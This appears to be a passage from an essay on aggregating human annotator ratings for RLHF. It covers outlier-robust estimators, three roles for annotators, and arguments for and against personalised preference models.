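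An estimator that rejects distant scores uses none of this information, so it treats a sincere 45 like a careless or dishonest one. Asking people to rate some items twice helps, because someone who gives 45 both times probably holds that view, while someone who gives 45 and then 90 may not have a view at all. But a bloc can easily repeat its scores, so this check identifies careless raters but not dishonest ones. It also misses people who consistently apply a different definition, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

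### Three roles for annotators

Whether researchers should reject a sincere minority view depends on why they asked people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

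In the second, annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project here because it did not select workers for agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

In the third, annotators have authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by their decisions. An ordinary group of paid annotators does not meet these conditions.

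These roles lead to different rules for outliers.

| Role | What a distant rating may mean | When rejecting it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The annotator misunderstood what the designers want | Whenever the designers disagree with it |
| Evidence about a fact | An error, or knowledge that the others lack | When the annotator's record or lack of expertise makes an error more likely |
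| Evidence about a community's views | A minority opinion, which is part of what the study is measuring | Only when it is not a real opinion from that community, as with a failed attention check or a duplicate account |
| Authority | A vote | Only when it breaks a rule set in advance, such as one vote per person |

Suppose the four people in the example panel's near bloc sincerely think the answer deserves 45. If the panel's job is to apply the designers' standard, the designers can read the answer and overrule either group. If the question is factual, a robust estimate is reasonable unless the four are the only experts. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, any single number is misleading, and the study should report that eight people gave scores around 70 and four gave 45.

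If the panel has authority, the median is a good choice for the result because no other score can beat it in a majority vote when everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own score. An estimator that gives the four no weight would take away their vote. Coordination is also less objectionable here than when ratings serve as evidence. Legislators often agree in advance to vote together, but four witnesses who have agreed on their story provide little more evidence than one.

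The same distinction applies to filtering the harm ratings, which improves the result if harm is a matter of fact and consistent raters judge it more accurately. But if the ratings are supposed to represent the public, filtering makes the public look more cautious than it is, because it removes some of the more permissive raters.

Coyne warns against mixing the roles without noticing. A company might say that its model reflects the community's values while removing annotators who disagree with its staff. The public would then hold the community partly responsible for the company's decisions. Vague instructions can also mix the roles. If annotators are told only that answers should be "harmless", some will apply company policy, some their own views, and some what they think most people believe. A robust estimator may then treat the smallest group as outliers. Coyne recommends splitting annotation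 into separate questions and choosing a role for each.

### Personal preferences and shared decisions

If people want different things, it may be better not to combine their ratings. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on combined preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist. In one of her examples, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful qualifications. A model trained on the combined data learns to be direct, which serves the 40% poorly. Someone in the minority on length, formality and technical detail gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

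When raters honestly disagree, robust estimation serves the minority worse than the mean does. Suppose 60% of users want answers of 100 words and 40% want 400. The mean is 220 words, which suits neither group. The median is 100 words, as is a redescending estimate that rejects the smaller group, so the result is the majority's preferred length and the minority's preference has no effect. No loss function produces a single length that suits both groups.

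Personalisation lets a model give different answers to users with different preferences. Gârbacea describes several methods, including storing a compact description of each user's preferences, training a small add-on to the model for each user, and including a user's past choices in the prompt. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing, she cites improvements of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models. Personalisation could also limit the effect of a bloc of coordinated raters, since their ratings would mainly change the answers they receive themselves. The protection is incomplete because new users have no history and must start from a model trained on everyone's ratings, including the bloc's.

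The main objection is that some decisions need one answer. Community Notes has to decide whether to show a note to all readers of a post, and a benchmark has to publish one ranking. If every user has a different model, it is also harder for regulators to audit the system, for users to know what to expect, and for anyone to hold the developer accountable. Some choices affect people other than the user, so when someone asks for instructions for a weapon, other people's preferences have to count too.

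Gârbacea accepts much of this but proposes limits on personalisation. Tone, length, format and technical level can vary freely between users. Value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others should be the same for everyone. She also warns that a detailed profile of someone's beliefs and weaknesses threatens their privacy and could help a system manipulate them, and that constant agreement from the system could keep people from changing their minds.

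With these limits, aggregation remains a problem, but for fewer questions. The PluriHarms ratings show that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and somebody has to set a common rule. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a way to challenge the outcome, but does not say how to combine the votes. Personalisation also depends on people having stable preferences. Gârbacea argues that tastes in style and level of detail are fairly stable, and that a system can treat changeable preferences differently. If someone scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different days, a personal model has no consistent preference to learn, while averaging over many people at least reduces the noise.
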